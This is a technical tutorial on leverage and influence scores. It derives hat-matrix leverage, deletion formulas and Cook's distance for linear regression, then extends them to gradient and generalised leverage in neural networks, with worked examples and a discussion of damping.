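# Leverage and Influence Scores for Finding Outliers and Explaining Predictions in Trained Nonlinear Models

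## Leverage, residuals and influence in linear regression

Leverage and influence scores measure how strongly a fitted model depends on each example it was fitted to. A leverage score measures how unusual an example is in the directions the model can respond to. An influence score measures how much a prediction would change if we reweighted, relabelled or removed the example. Statisticians developed both for linear regression in the 1960s and 1970s to check whether one or two odd measurements had determined the result. Machine learning researchers now compute versions of these scores for neural networks to find mislabelled data, detect unusual inputs and trace a prediction back to the data that produced it.

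Linear regression is the natural place to start because every score has an exact formula there, and anyone can check the formula by refitting.

### Least squares on five points

A training point is one input and its label, the value that the model should reproduce. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. For a straight line, the formula is $\hat y = a + bx$, and the parameters are the intercept $a$ and the slope $b$. The residual of a training point is its label minus the model's prediction for it, $r_i = y_i - \hat y_i$. Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, finds the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared residuals.

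Take five training points with inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Four of them lie exactly on the line $y = x$. The last lies far to the right and well below it. The mean input is 4 and the mean label is 3, so

$$b = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-4)(y_i-3)}{\sum_i (x_i-4)^2} = \frac{20}{50} = 0.4, \qquad a = 3 - 0.4 \times 4 = 1.4.$$

The predictions are 1.8, 2.2, 2.6, 3.0 and 5.4, and the residuals are -0.8, -0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and -0.4. Someone who looked for outliers by checking for large residuals would pick the point at $x = 4$ and miss the point at $x = 10$, which is the one that breaks the pattern.

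The general formulas use gradients. The gradient of a quantity is the list of rates at which it changes as each parameter changes and the others stay fixed. For the straight line, raising $a$ by one unit raises the prediction by 1, and raising $b$ by one raises it by $x$, so the gradient of the prediction is $(1, x)$. In a linear model, the gradient of a prediction is therefore the input with a 1 in front for the intercept.

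The $n \times p$ matrix $X$ has one row $x_i^\top$ per training point and one column per parameter. The fitted parameters $\hat\beta$ minimize the sum of squared residuals, so the gradient of that sum is zero at $\hat\beta$. This gives $X^\top(y - X\hat\beta) = 0$, and hence $\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$. The inverse exists as long as no column of $X$ is a linear combination of the others.

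### The hat matrix and leverage

Multiplying $\hat\beta$ by $X$ gives the predictions at the training inputs, usually called fitted values:

$$\hat y = Hy, \qquad H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top.$$

$H$ is called the hat matrix because it maps $y$ to $\hat{y}$. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit the name to the statistician John Tukey. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the labels, and $h_{ij}$ is how much fitted value $i$ changes when label $j$ increases by one unit. The diagonal entry $h_{ii}$, or $h_i$ for short, is the leverage of point $i$, which measures how much the point's fitted value changes with its own label.

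The formula for $H$ doesn't include the labels, so leverage depends only on the inputs. Carnegie Mellon's lecture notes *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) illustrate this with an example in which the leverages are the same whether the labels record economic mobility or Bigfoot sightings.

Two facts make the numbers readable. First, leverages lie between 0 and 1. The hat matrix is symmetric, and applying it twice is the same as applying it once ($H^2 = H$), because fitting a line to points already on a line changes nothing. Reading off the diagonal of $H^2 = H$ gives

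$$h_i = h_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} h_{ij}^2 \;\ge\; h_i^2,$$

which is only possible for $0 \le h_i \le 1$. At $h_i = 1$ the fit passes through the point whatever its label, and one parameter in effect serves that point alone.

Second, leverages sum to the number of parameters, $p$. Moving the first factor of a matrix product to the end doesn't change the product's trace (the sum of its diagonal entries), so $\operatorname{tr}(X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top) = \operatorname{tr}((X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top X)$, which is the trace of the $p \times p$ identity matrix, or $p$. The average leverage is therefore $p/n$. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest examining any point with leverage above $2p/n$. The statistics package Minitab uses $3p/n$, according to Penn State's online course text *Influential Points*.

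For a straight line the leverage has a short form,

$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i - \bar x)^2}{\sum_k (x_k - \bar x)^2},$$

with $\bar x$ the mean input. In the example the squared distances from the mean are 9, 4, 1, 0 and 36, with a total of 50, so the leverages are 0.38, 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.92. They add up to 2, one for the intercept and one for the slope. Raise the label at $x = 10$ by one unit and the line at $x = 10$ rises by 0.92. The cutoff $2p/n$ is 0.8, which this point exceeds. The cutoff $3p/n$ is 1.2, which no point could ever exceed, so these rules of thumb need some care in small data sets.

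With one input, a scatter plot is enough to find unusual points. Leverage is more useful with several inputs, where a point can have an unusual combination of values even if no single value is unusual. Hoaglin and Welsch give an example with ten wood beams, using specific gravity and moisture content as inputs and strength as the label. Beam 4 has the highest leverage, 0.604, just over the cutoff of 0.6, although neither of its input values is extreme. The other beams lie along a rough sloping band, and beam 4 sits off to one side. The inputs vary little across the band, and the Carnegie Mellon notes explain that distance from the centre adds more to leverage in directions where the inputs vary little.

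### Removing a point without refitting

The direct way to learn how much a fit depends on a point is to refit the model without it. *Influential Instances*, a textbook chapter on interpreting machine learning models, estimates that doing this for each of 1,000 training points would take almost three years if the model takes a day to train. In linear regression, the same information can be obtained without refitting.

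Write $\hat y_{(i)}$ for the prediction at $x_i$ from a model fitted without point $i$. Now put the point back with a made-up label, exactly $\hat y_{(i)}$. The line through the other points already passes through it, so it adds nothing to the sum of squared residuals and that line is still the best one. The fit without point $i$ is therefore the same as the fit to all $n$ points with $\hat y_{(i)}$ in place of $y_i$. Leverage gives the effect of that swap, since the fitted value moves by $h_i$ times the change in the label:

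$$\hat y_{(i)} = \hat y_i + h_i\,(\hat y_{(i)} - y_i).$$

Solving for the difference yields the deletion formula, and adding $r_i$ to both sides yields the residual that the point has against a model fitted without it:

$$\hat y_i - \hat y_{(i)} = \frac{h_i\, r_i}{1 - h_i}, \qquad y_i - \hat y_{(i)} = \frac{r_i}{1-h_i}.$$

These results are exact whenever $h_i < 1$. If a point has leverage 1, removing it leaves data that do not determine all the parameters.

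For the point at $x = 10$, the change is $0.92 \times (-0.4)/0.08 = -4.6$, so removing it moves the prediction there from 5.4 to 10, as expected, because the four remaining points lie on $y = x$. Its residual against the refitted line is -5, more than twelve times its original residual. For the point at $x = 4$, which had the largest residual, the change is $0.2 \times 1.0/0.8 = 0.25$. Removing it lowers the prediction there from 3.0 to 2.75 but leaves the slope at 0.4, because a point at the mean input does not affect the slope.

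The same argument covers predictions elsewhere. Removing point $i$ changes the prediction at any input $x_0$ by

$$\hat y(x_0) - \hat y_{(i)}(x_0) = x_0^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i \,\frac{r_i}{1-h_i}.$$

At $x_0 = 1$, for instance, removing the point at $x = 10$ changes the prediction from 1.8 to 1.0. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) describes this expression as the prediction's response to one point's label, multiplied by that point's residual and a leverage correction for removing the point entirely. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of a small change in a point's weight, use the same response and residual but omit the correction. For a point with leverage 0.92, the correction is a factor of 12.5.

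### Cook's distance

Removing a point generally changes every prediction, so a single score per point has to combine the changes somehow. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed the combination that now carries his name:

$$D_i = \frac{\sum_k (\hat y_k - \hat y_{k(i)})^2}{p\,s^2} = \frac{r_i^2}{p\,s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{\sum_k r_k^2}{n-p}.$$

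Here $\hat y_{k(i)}$ is the prediction for point $k$ when the model is fitted without point $i$, and $s^2$ estimates the variance of the label noise. The second form follows from the deletion formula and can be computed from the original fit alone. In the example the squared residuals sum to 2, so $s^2 = 2/3$ and $p\,s^2 = 4/3$.

| Input | Label | Prediction | Residual | Leverage | Prediction after removal | Cook's distance |
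|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | -0.8 | 0.38 | 2.29 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | -0.2 | 0.28 | 2.28 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 2.49 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 2.75 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.4 | -0.4 | 0.92 | 10.00 | 17.25 |

The point at $x = 10$ has a score of about 17.3, compared with 0.23 for the point with the largest residual. The point at $x = 1$ has a smaller residual but more leverage than the point at $x = 4$, and its score is twice as high.

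Cook interpreted $D_i$ using confidence regions, the sets of parameter values that are compatible with the data at a stated level. Comparing $D_i$ with the $F$ distribution on $p$ and $n-p$ degrees of freedom shows which region's edge the estimate reaches when point $i$ is removed. For an uncomplicated analysis, he wanted the estimate to stay well inside, for example, the 10% region when any one point is removed. Removing the point at $x = 4$ moves the estimate to the edge of roughly the 20% region, and removing the one at $x = 10$ moves it to the edge of the 98% region. With only five points, the large difference between these percentages matters more than either value.

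Cook also split the score into two factors. Residuals at high-leverage points are small by construction, because their variance is $\sigma^2(1-h_i)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the true noise variance. Dividing each residual by its own standard error corrects for this and gives the studentised residual, $t_i = r_i/(s\sqrt{1-h_i})$. Then

$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}.$$

He gives the example of four points with studentised residuals of 1, 1.732, 3 and 5.196 and leverages of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, respectively. All four have the same Cook's distance. The two with the larger residuals look like bad labels. The other two are influential because of where their inputs lie, and no test on the residuals would single them out.

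### Unusual inputs, badly fitted labels and influential points

A training point can have an unusual input, a badly fitted label or a large effect on the fit, and any one of these can occur without much of the others. Sources define "outlier" differently. Penn State uses it only for a point whose label departs from the trend, while *Influential Instances* uses it for a point far from the rest of the data. A definition that covers both is a point that does not fit the pattern of the rest, through its input, its label or the pairing of the two.

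Penn State's course text distinguishes the cases by adding a single point to a data set of 20 points, in a different place each time. The slope is 5.12 without the extra point and 5.04 when the point is in the middle of the input range with a label far off the trend. When the point is far out at $x = 14$ but close to the trend, its leverage is 0.358 and the slope is 4.93. The slope changes substantially, to 3.32, only when the point is both far out and off the trend. The text counts the first of these points as not influential, which is fair for the line itself, but that point nearly doubles the standard error of the slope, from 0.200 to 0.363. In the five-point example, changing the label at $x = 10$ from 5 to 10 would put all the points on one line. That point's leverage would still be 0.92, but removing it would not change the line.

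In real data, the most influential point need not have the largest residual or the highest leverage. Among the wood beams, beam 6 has the largest residual, 0.450, followed by beam 1 at -0.444. Removing beam 1 shifts each coefficient by roughly 1.0 to 1.5 standard errors, and so does removing beam 4, whose residual is only -0.167. Removing beam 6 has about a quarter of that effect. Cook also analysed US employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 has the largest studentised residual and 1962 has the highest leverage, but 1951 is the most influential.

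Many other scores exist. *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression* (Chatterjee and Hadi, 1986) called the number of scores bewildering and concluded that three of them, along with some plots, are enough for an analyst. Hoaglin and Welsch preferred to look at leverages and studentised residuals separately before combining them, and Cook recommended printing the two factors of his distance next to it.

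All of these scores remove one point at a time, so they can miss points that are influential as a group. Suppose the point at $x = 10$ appears twice in the data. Removing one copy moves the prediction there by only 0.19, because the other copy keeps the fitted line close to it. Each copy has a Cook's distance of 0.07, down from 17.25 for the single point and lower than the score of the point at $x = 4$. Removing both copies still moves the prediction to 10. Checking every pair, or every group of ten, soon becomes impractical, since the number of groups of size $k$ grows like $n^k$. The Carnegie Mellon notes give no formula for this problem and advise thinking about it instead.

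A high score also doesn't determine what to do about the point. Hoaglin and Welsch treat the scores as clues to follow up and warn against discarding data automatically, partly because extreme inputs often carry the most information about the slope. The five points could come from a straight line with one typing error, or equally from a relation that flattens out at large $x$. In the second case, the straight line is the wrong model and the point at $x = 10$ is the most valuable one in the set.

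### From linear to nonlinear models

A neural network has no hat matrix of this kind, because its predictions are not weighted sums of the labels. Close to its trained parameters, though, it behaves almost like a model that has one. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the prediction at input $x$ with parameters $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the trained values. For $\theta$ near $\hat\theta$,

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\hat\theta) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\hat\theta)^\top(\theta - \hat\theta).$$

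The right-hand side is linear in $\theta$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\hat\theta)$ takes the place of the input in linear regression. Linearising a model means replacing it with this approximation.

The approximation is linear only in the parameters. At $\theta = \hat\theta$ it equals the network at every input, so as a function of $x$ it is as complicated as the network itself, as *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) points out. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) linearises around the random parameters from which training starts, which is convenient for studying how training proceeds. Studying a finished model requires linearising around its trained parameters instead.

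For squared error, *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) subtracts the trained model's predictions from the labels and regresses the residuals on the gradients. The matrix of gradients, with one row per training point, replaces $X$, and leverage and the deletion formula carry over. Geertsema and Geertsema list much earlier extensions of the regression diagnostics to logistic regression in 1981 and to nonlinear models in the early 1990s, followed by a generalised leverage computed directly as the derivative of a nonlinear model's fitted values with respect to the labels.

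Nodet and George state that the linearisation assumes the higher-order terms are negligible when the training data change. In support, they cite experiments in which the linearised model closely tracked training after a short initial phase. These results are encouraging, but they concern training on a fixed data set, and removing a highly influential point may move the parameters too far for the approximation to hold.

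The limit is easy to see in a model with one parameter, such as $f(x;\theta) = e^{\theta x}$ with a trained value of $\hat\theta = 0.5$. The gradient is $x e^{\theta x}$, which is 1.6 at $x = 1$ and 29.6 at $x = 4$, so the linear formula treats an input four times as large as if it were about eighteen times as large. If $\theta$ moves to 0.51, the formula gives 7.685 at $x = 4$, close to the true value of 7.691. If $\theta$ moves to 0.7, the formula gives 13.3, while the true value is 16.4.

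## Computing leverage from a trained model's gradients

Gradient leverage is ordinary leverage with the gradient of the model's output in place of the input. Computing it takes one pass over the training data after training has finished, and no refitting. Let $g_i = \nabla_\theta f(x_i;\hat\theta)$ be the gradient at training point $i$. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute $g_i$ for every training point, with the parameters fixed at their trained values.
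2. Stack the gradients as the rows of an $n \times p$ matrix $J$.
3. Read off the diagonal of $J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top$, which is
$$h_i = g_i^\top (J^\top J)^{-1} g_i.$$

Step 1 uses the gradient of the model's output, which is easy to confuse with the gradient of the loss. For squared error, the loss gradient has the residual as a factor, so using it would give a perfectly fitted point a leverage score of zero, however unusual its input.

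In linear regression, $J = X$ and the formula gives the usual leverages. For nonlinear models, the scores still lie between 0 and 1, and they sum to $p$ if the columns of $J$ are linearly independent. These scores depend indirectly on the labels, because the gradients depend on $\hat\theta$, which is fitted to the labels. *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Plummer, 2025) points out this indirect dependence for models beyond linear regression.

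In *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, Fadnavis (2026) calls leverage computed from a trained model's gradients "gradient leverage". *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) applies the same formula to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

Rivals and Personnaz (2004), in *Jacobian conditioning analysis for model validation*, recommend computing leverages from the singular value decomposition $J = USV^\top$, which is better than inverting $J^\top J$ directly. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the singular values $s_k$, the strength of $J$ in each direction. The leverage of point $i$ is the sum of the squared entries in row $i$ of $U$, over the columns with nonzero $s_k$. This works even when $J^\top J$ has no inverse, in which case the leverages sum to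 the rank of $J$ (its number of independent columns). The QR decomposition, which takes less computation, is just as accurate when the columns of $J$ are independent.

On 10,000 random test matrices that were close to singular, the sum of the leverages computed from $U$ matched its known value to about 16 digits, while a formula that divides by the singular values was off by about $10^{-4}$.

### Classifiers need weights

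A two-class classifier usually outputs a logit $f$, which corresponds to a probability $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. In logistic regression, the logit is a linear function of the input. Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, extended leverage to this model and remarked that suitable software provides the scores with almost no extra work.

Training by maximum likelihood makes $\sum_i (y_i - \pi_i)x_i$ zero. Raising label $y_i$ by a small amount therefore moves the parameters by $(X^\top W X)^{-1}x_i$ per unit, where $W$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $w_i = \pi_i(1-\pi_i)$. The fitted probability then moves by $w_i x_i^\top$ times that change, so

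$$h_i = w_i\, x_i^\top (X^\top W X)^{-1} x_i.$$

The leverage scores $h_i$ are the diagonal entries of Pregibon's weighted hat matrix, $W^{1/2}X(X^\top W X)^{-1}X^\top W^{1/2}$. Rodríguez explains that, as in linear regression, the variance of a residual is about $1-h_i$ times the variance of the label. For a neural network classifier, the logit's gradient $g_i$ replaces $x_i$, the $i$-th row of $X$.

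The weights can change how the points rank by leverage. For example, a logistic regression with one parameter and no intercept, fitted to inputs 1, 2 and 12 with labels 0, 1 and 1, has a fitted parameter of 0.463. The last three columns of the table give the leverages computed from the logit's gradients without weights, the same gradients with weights, and the probability's gradients without weights.

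| Input | Label | Fitted probability | Logit, no weights | Logit, weighted | Probability, no weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

The input 12 ranks first, second or last, depending on the output. It is far from the other inputs, but the model is nearly certain there, and a small change in the label hardly moves a probability so close to 1. For a classifier trained by maximum likelihood, the weighted column shows how strongly each fitted probability responds to its own label, while the unweighted logit column better shows how unusual the input is. The last column would suit a model trained with squared error on the probabilities.

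All three describe small changes. If the label at 12 flips from 1 to 0 and we refit the model, the probability there falls from 0.996 to 0.06, almost three times the drop that a leverage of 0.34 implies. There is also no standard cutoff for a large value. *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, part of the documentation for the statistics package SAS, gives none because the distributions of these diagnostics are generally unknown, and it offers plots instead.

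### Generalised leverage

Gradient leverage is exact for the linearised model. For the nonlinear model, the corresponding quantity is the derivative of a fitted value with respect to its own label, $\partial \hat y_i/\partial y_i$. St. Laurent and Cook (1992), in *Leverage and superleverage in nonlinear regression*, developed it for least squares. They called it Jacobian leverage and used "generalised leverage" for the ratio of the change in the fitted value to a finite change in the label. Wei, Hu and Fung (1998), in *Generalized Leverage and its Applications*, called the derivative generalised leverage, and the term has that meaning here.

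The derivation starts from the condition that training has reached a minimum. For a loss equal to half the sum of squared residuals, the condition is $\sum_i r_i g_i = 0$. If label $y_j$ changes slightly, the parameters must move so that the sum stays at zero. Differentiating the sum with respect to $y_j$ gives three contributions. The label appears directly in $r_j$, which contributes $g_j$. The parameters change every prediction, which contributes $-J^\top J\,\partial\hat\theta/\partial y_j$. They also change every gradient, which contributes $\sum_i r_i \nabla^2_\theta f(x_i)\,\partial\hat\theta/\partial y_j$, where $\nabla^2_\theta f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Setting the total to zero,

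$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial y_j} = H^{-1}g_j, \qquad H = J^\top J - \sum_i r_i\,\nabla^2_\theta f(x_i;\hat\theta).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. (The letter stands for the Hessian from here on, and no longer for the hat matrix.) The fitted value moves by $g_i^\top$ times the change in the parameters, so the generalised leverage is

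$$\frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial y_i} = g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

Wei and colleagues derived a version for a much wider class of losses. *Influence diagnostics in Birnbaum-Saunders nonlinear regression models* (2009) restates it for maximum likelihood as $D(-\ell_{\theta\theta})^{-1}\ell_{\theta y}$. $D$ contains the derivatives of the fitted values with respect to the parameters, and the other two factors contain second derivatives of the log-likelihood $\ell$. With normal noise this reduces to the formula above, and for logistic regression it gives Pregibon's weighted leverage.

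A two-point example shows how much the extra term in $H$ can matter. The model is $f(x) = e^{\theta x}$, the inputs are 1 and 2, and the labels are chosen so that the fitted parameter is $\hat\theta = 0$. Both fitted values are then 1. The gradients $xe^{\theta x}$ are 1 and 2, so $J^\top J = 5$ and the gradient leverages are $1/5 = 0.2$ and $4/5 = 0.8$. The second derivatives $x^2e^{\theta x}$ are 1 and 4.

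| Labels | Residuals | $H$ | Gradient leverages | Generalised leverages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 0.25 | 1.5, -0.75 | $5 + 1.5 = 6.5$ | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.154, 0.615 |
| -0.5, 1.75 | -1.5, 0.75 | $5 - 1.5 = 3.5$ | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.286, 1.143 |

The gradient leverages are the same for both sets of labels because $\hat\theta$ is the same. The generalised leverages differ by almost a factor of two, and one of them exceeds 1, which is impossible in linear regression. St. Laurent and Cook called this superleverage. Refitting confirms that the leverage exceeds 1, since raising the label at $x = 2$ by 0.1, from 1.75 to 1.85, raises the fitted value by 0.113, from 1 to 1.113.

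The reason is that the pair of fitted values $(e^\theta, e^{2\theta})$ moves along a parabola as $\theta$ varies. Least squares picks the point on the parabola closest to the labels. Both sets of labels lie 1.68 from the fitted point $(1,1)$, on opposite sides of the curve. The radius of curvature there is 5.59, so this distance is 0.3 times the radius. Curvature multiplies the fitted values' response to a label change by $1/(1+0.3) = 0.77$ for the labels outside the bend and by $1/(1-0.3) = 1.43$ for those inside. Multiplying the gradient leverages by these factors gives the last column of the table.

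### What the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out

Dropping the second-derivative term leaves $J^\top J$, the Gauss-Newton matrix, and turns generalised leverage back into gradient leverage. For logistic loss the matrix is $J^\top W J$. The approximation is convenient because it needs only first derivatives and keeps leverages between 0 and 1.

The dropped term is small if the residuals are small, if the model is nearly linear in its parameters, or if positive and negative contributions cancel. *Leverage, local influence and curvature in nonlinear regression* (St Laurent and Cook, 1993) traced the difference between the two leverages to curvature in the direction of the residuals, as the parabola shows. SAS's NLIN procedure prints both leverages, and its documentation, *The NLIN Procedure*, cites St Laurent and Cook for the result that the two leverages are identical only if the model fits the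 data exactly or is intrinsically linear, meaning that the set of possible fitted values is flat.

In the two-point example, the approximation is off by 30% in each direction, but it cannot change the ranking because the model has only one parameter, so $H$ is a single number that divides every score. With several parameters, $H$ can differ from $J^\top J$ by different amounts in different directions in parameter space, which can change the ranking.

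Geertsema and Geertsema measured how much accuracy is lost when a Gauss-Newton matrix replaces the exact Hessian in small neural networks with one hidden layer. They changed training labels at random, predicted the resulting shifts in the model's predictions, and compared these with the shifts after refitting. They scored accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a method no better than always guessing the average shift. With the exact Hessian, the median $R^2$ was 0.99 to 1.00 on three tabular data sets and 0.92 on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. With a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, it fell to between 0.93 and 0.96 on the tabular data and to 0.74 on MNIST. Part of the loss may come from the damping rather than from the term that the Gauss-Newton matrix omits. The test also covers predictions at other inputs, so it checks more than leverage requires.

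The exact Hessian also has drawbacks. In *Robust Analysis of M-Estimators of Nonlinear Models*, Neugebauer (1996) observes that generalised leverage has no upper limit, so there is no fixed scale for judging whether a value is large. Neugebauer also shows that one bad point can hide another. In an example with seven points, the last two mislabelled, the last point had a standardised score of 6.24 and its neighbour only 0.01. This example is only suggestive, because the fit minimised absolute residuals and the leverage formula assumes squared ones.

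The deletion formula from linear regression can also give meaningless results with generalised leverage. For the point with leverage 1.143 in the example, $r_i/(1-h_i)$ is -5.25, while the residual after removing the point approaches 1.75. Finally, the Hessian of a network that has not quite reached a minimum may have directions of negative curvature, which can make the leverages negative. Gauss-Newton leverage avoids these problems and is usually the better default for finding unusual points. The exact Hessian is worth computing when the size of the response matters and the model is small.

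### Finding points that a network overfits

*Withdrawing an example from the training set* (Monari and Dreyfus, 2000) interprets $h_i/p$ as the fraction of the parameters used to fit point $i$. It also derives $r_i/(1-h_i)$ as an approximation to a point's leave-one-out error, the error on the point after refitting without it. The approximation assumes that removing the point moves the parameters only slightly and that the Gauss-Newton matrix is accurate enough.

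In *Local Overfitting Control via Leverages* (2002), Monari and Dreyfus used these results to choose between neural networks. They computed two numbers for each trained network:

$$E_p = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\left(\frac{r_i}{1-h_i}\right)^2}, \qquad \mu = \frac1n\sum_i\sqrt{\frac{n\,h_i}{p}}.$$

$E_p$ estimates the typical leave-one-out error. $\mu$ equals 1 when every point has the average leverage $p/n$ and falls as leverage concentrates in a few points. Among networks with similar $E_p$, they preferred the one with the highest $\mu$.

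Their first test used 50 noisy samples of $(\sin x)/x$. They trained a network with four hidden neurons (the units between input and output) from 500 random starting points. The columns of $J$ were not independent in about 70% of the solutions, including the one with the lowest training error. In the other solutions, $E_p$ ranged from about equal to the training error to many times larger, so they could not tell from training error alone which networks depended on a few points.

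The best networks with two and four hidden neurons had about the same $E_p$, but $\mu$ was 0.98 for the smaller one and 0.96 for the larger. The smaller network also had the lower error on 100 new points. Many of the larger network's parameters were used to fit a stretch of the curve with few samples.

In a second test, Monari and Dreyfus generated data from a network with five hidden neurons, so the correct number was known. They then trained networks with one to nine hidden neurons on 300 of the points. The network with the highest $\mu$ had five, and it also had the lowest error on the 500 remaining points and almost the same parameters as the original. Actual leave-one-out refitting did worse on this test. Removing a point, refitting, putting it back and refitting again often led to a different solution, so the measured errors were not those of the network under study.

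The leverage method was then tested on a published benchmark with two inputs, using 1,000 simulated training sets. With 500 points per set, the method's squared error on new data exceeded the noise by 3% on average. The best figure in the earlier publication was 28%, and weight decay, which penalises large parameters, reached 2% using the true noise level. With only 100 points per set, the excess was 126% for the leverage method and 54% for weight decay. Discarding the 3% of test inputs with the widest confidence intervals reduced the leverage method's excess to 27%.

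Rivals and Personnaz correctly point out that this last figure is not comparable with results on the full test set. But the intervals do not use the test labels, so the figure is still evidence that a few inputs in sparsely covered regions caused most of the error.

Monari and Dreyfus also applied the method in industry, to predict the diameter of spot welds on car bodies. Measuring a weld requires tearing it apart, and the project began with only 250 welds. The confidence intervals, which depend on leverage, showed the engineers where further welds would be most informative. For one type of steel sheet, $E_p$ was 0.27 mm on welds about 5 mm across.

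Rivals and Personnaz also criticised the method's numerical side. Monari and Dreyfus rejected a network if its computed leverages fell outside 0 to 1 or failed to sum to $p$. Rivals and Personnaz trained networks on 50 points from a similar curve and found that those with three and four hidden neurons passed this check even though the confidence intervals computed from $J^\top J$ were unreliable. They recommend checking the condition number of $J$, its largest singular value divided by its smallest, and rejecting networks above $10^8$, because forming $J^\top J$ squares the condition number and $10^{16}$ exhausts the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. The network with two hidden neurons had a condition number of 840, and those with three and four were above $10^9$.

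The leverages in these networks were still informative about individual points. With four hidden neurons, four points had leverages above 0.5. Two were at the ends of the input range, and two were overfitted points in between, one of which had a leverage of 0.9999998. Yet this network had the lowest error on new data, 0.0044 compared with 0.0069 for the network with two hidden neurons. A model fits a point with leverage near 1 almost exactly, but having such a point does not mean that the model predicts worse overall.

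### More parameters than training points

All of these networks had fewer parameters than training points. Most current neural networks have far more, and gradient leverage then no longer distinguishes between points. If the $n$ gradients are linearly independent, $J$ has full row rank and the linearised model can fit any $n$ labels exactly. Raising one label by one unit then raises its fitted value by one unit and leaves the others unchanged, so every leverage is 1.

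Because $J^\top J$ has no inverse, the least-squares solution with the smallest parameter change is used instead. It replaces the hat matrix with $J J^\top (J J^\top)^{-1}$, which is the identity, so every point has a leverage of 1 unless its gradient is linearly dependent on those of other points. For example, two identical inputs each have a leverage of 0.5 if their shared gradient is linearly independent of all the others.

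The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it:

$$h_i(\lambda) = g_i^\top(J^\top J + \lambda I)^{-1}g_i = \left[K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\right]_{ii}, \qquad K = JJ^\top.$$

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that the Hessian of a neural network may not be invertible, but the damped Gauss-Newton matrix always is. The second form of the leverage is useful when $p$ is large, because $K$, whose entries are the inner products between pairs of gradients, is only $n \times n$.

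In terms of the singular value decomposition,

$$h_i(\lambda) = \sum_k u_{ik}^2\,\frac{s_k^2}{s_k^2+\lambda}.$$

Damping gives each direction a weight between 0 and 1, $s_k^2/(s_k^2+\lambda)$. The weight is close to 1 if the training data determine the direction strongly ($s_k^2$ much larger than $\lambda$) and close to 0 if they barely determine it. The damped leverages sum to the effective number of parameters, $\sum_k s_k^2/(s_k^2+\lambda)$, which can be far below both $p$ and $n$.

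Damping has an exact meaning if training included a matching penalty on the size of the parameters. In Plummer's Bayesian version of linear regression, a prior on the parameters adds a damping term to the hat matrix, and the leverages again sum to an effective number of parameters. For linear regression with a penalty of $\lambda\|\theta\|^2/2$, *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for removing a point, equivalent to the usual deletion formula with damped leverage. If training used no penalty, $\lambda$ is a numerical device, and the leverages describe a slightly less flexible model than the trained one. Damping also changes what an influence estimate means.

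### Choosing the damping and the layers

The amount of damping affects the ranking as well as the size of the scores. Suppose that a model with four parameters has three training points with these gradients:

- A: $(3, 0.3, 0, 0)$
- B: $(3, -0.3, 0, 0)$
- C: $(0, 0, 1, 0)$

A and B have long gradients that are almost parallel. C has a short gradient in a direction of its own.

| $\lambda$ | Leverage of A and of B | Leverage of C | Effective number of parameters |
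|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 2.55 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

C ranks first with light damping and last with heavy damping. When $\lambda$ is very small, $1 - h_i(\lambda)$ is approximately $\lambda$ divided by the squared distance from $g_i$ to the nearest linear combination of the other gradients, so the points with the largest distances rank highest. When $\lambda$ is very large, $h_i(\lambda)$ is approximately $\|g_i\|^2/\lambda$, so the ranking depends only on gradient length.

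Some attribution methods, including the one in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, scale gradients to a common length so that long ones do not dominate, which can change the ranking again.

Damping also makes leverage depend on units. In linear regression, recording an input in grams instead of kilograms changes the damped leverages but not the ordinary ones. Unless the training penalty supplies a value of $\lambda$, no single value is correct for every purpose. One precaution is to compute the leverages for several values of $\lambda$, each ten times the last, and to look first at the points that rank high for all of them.

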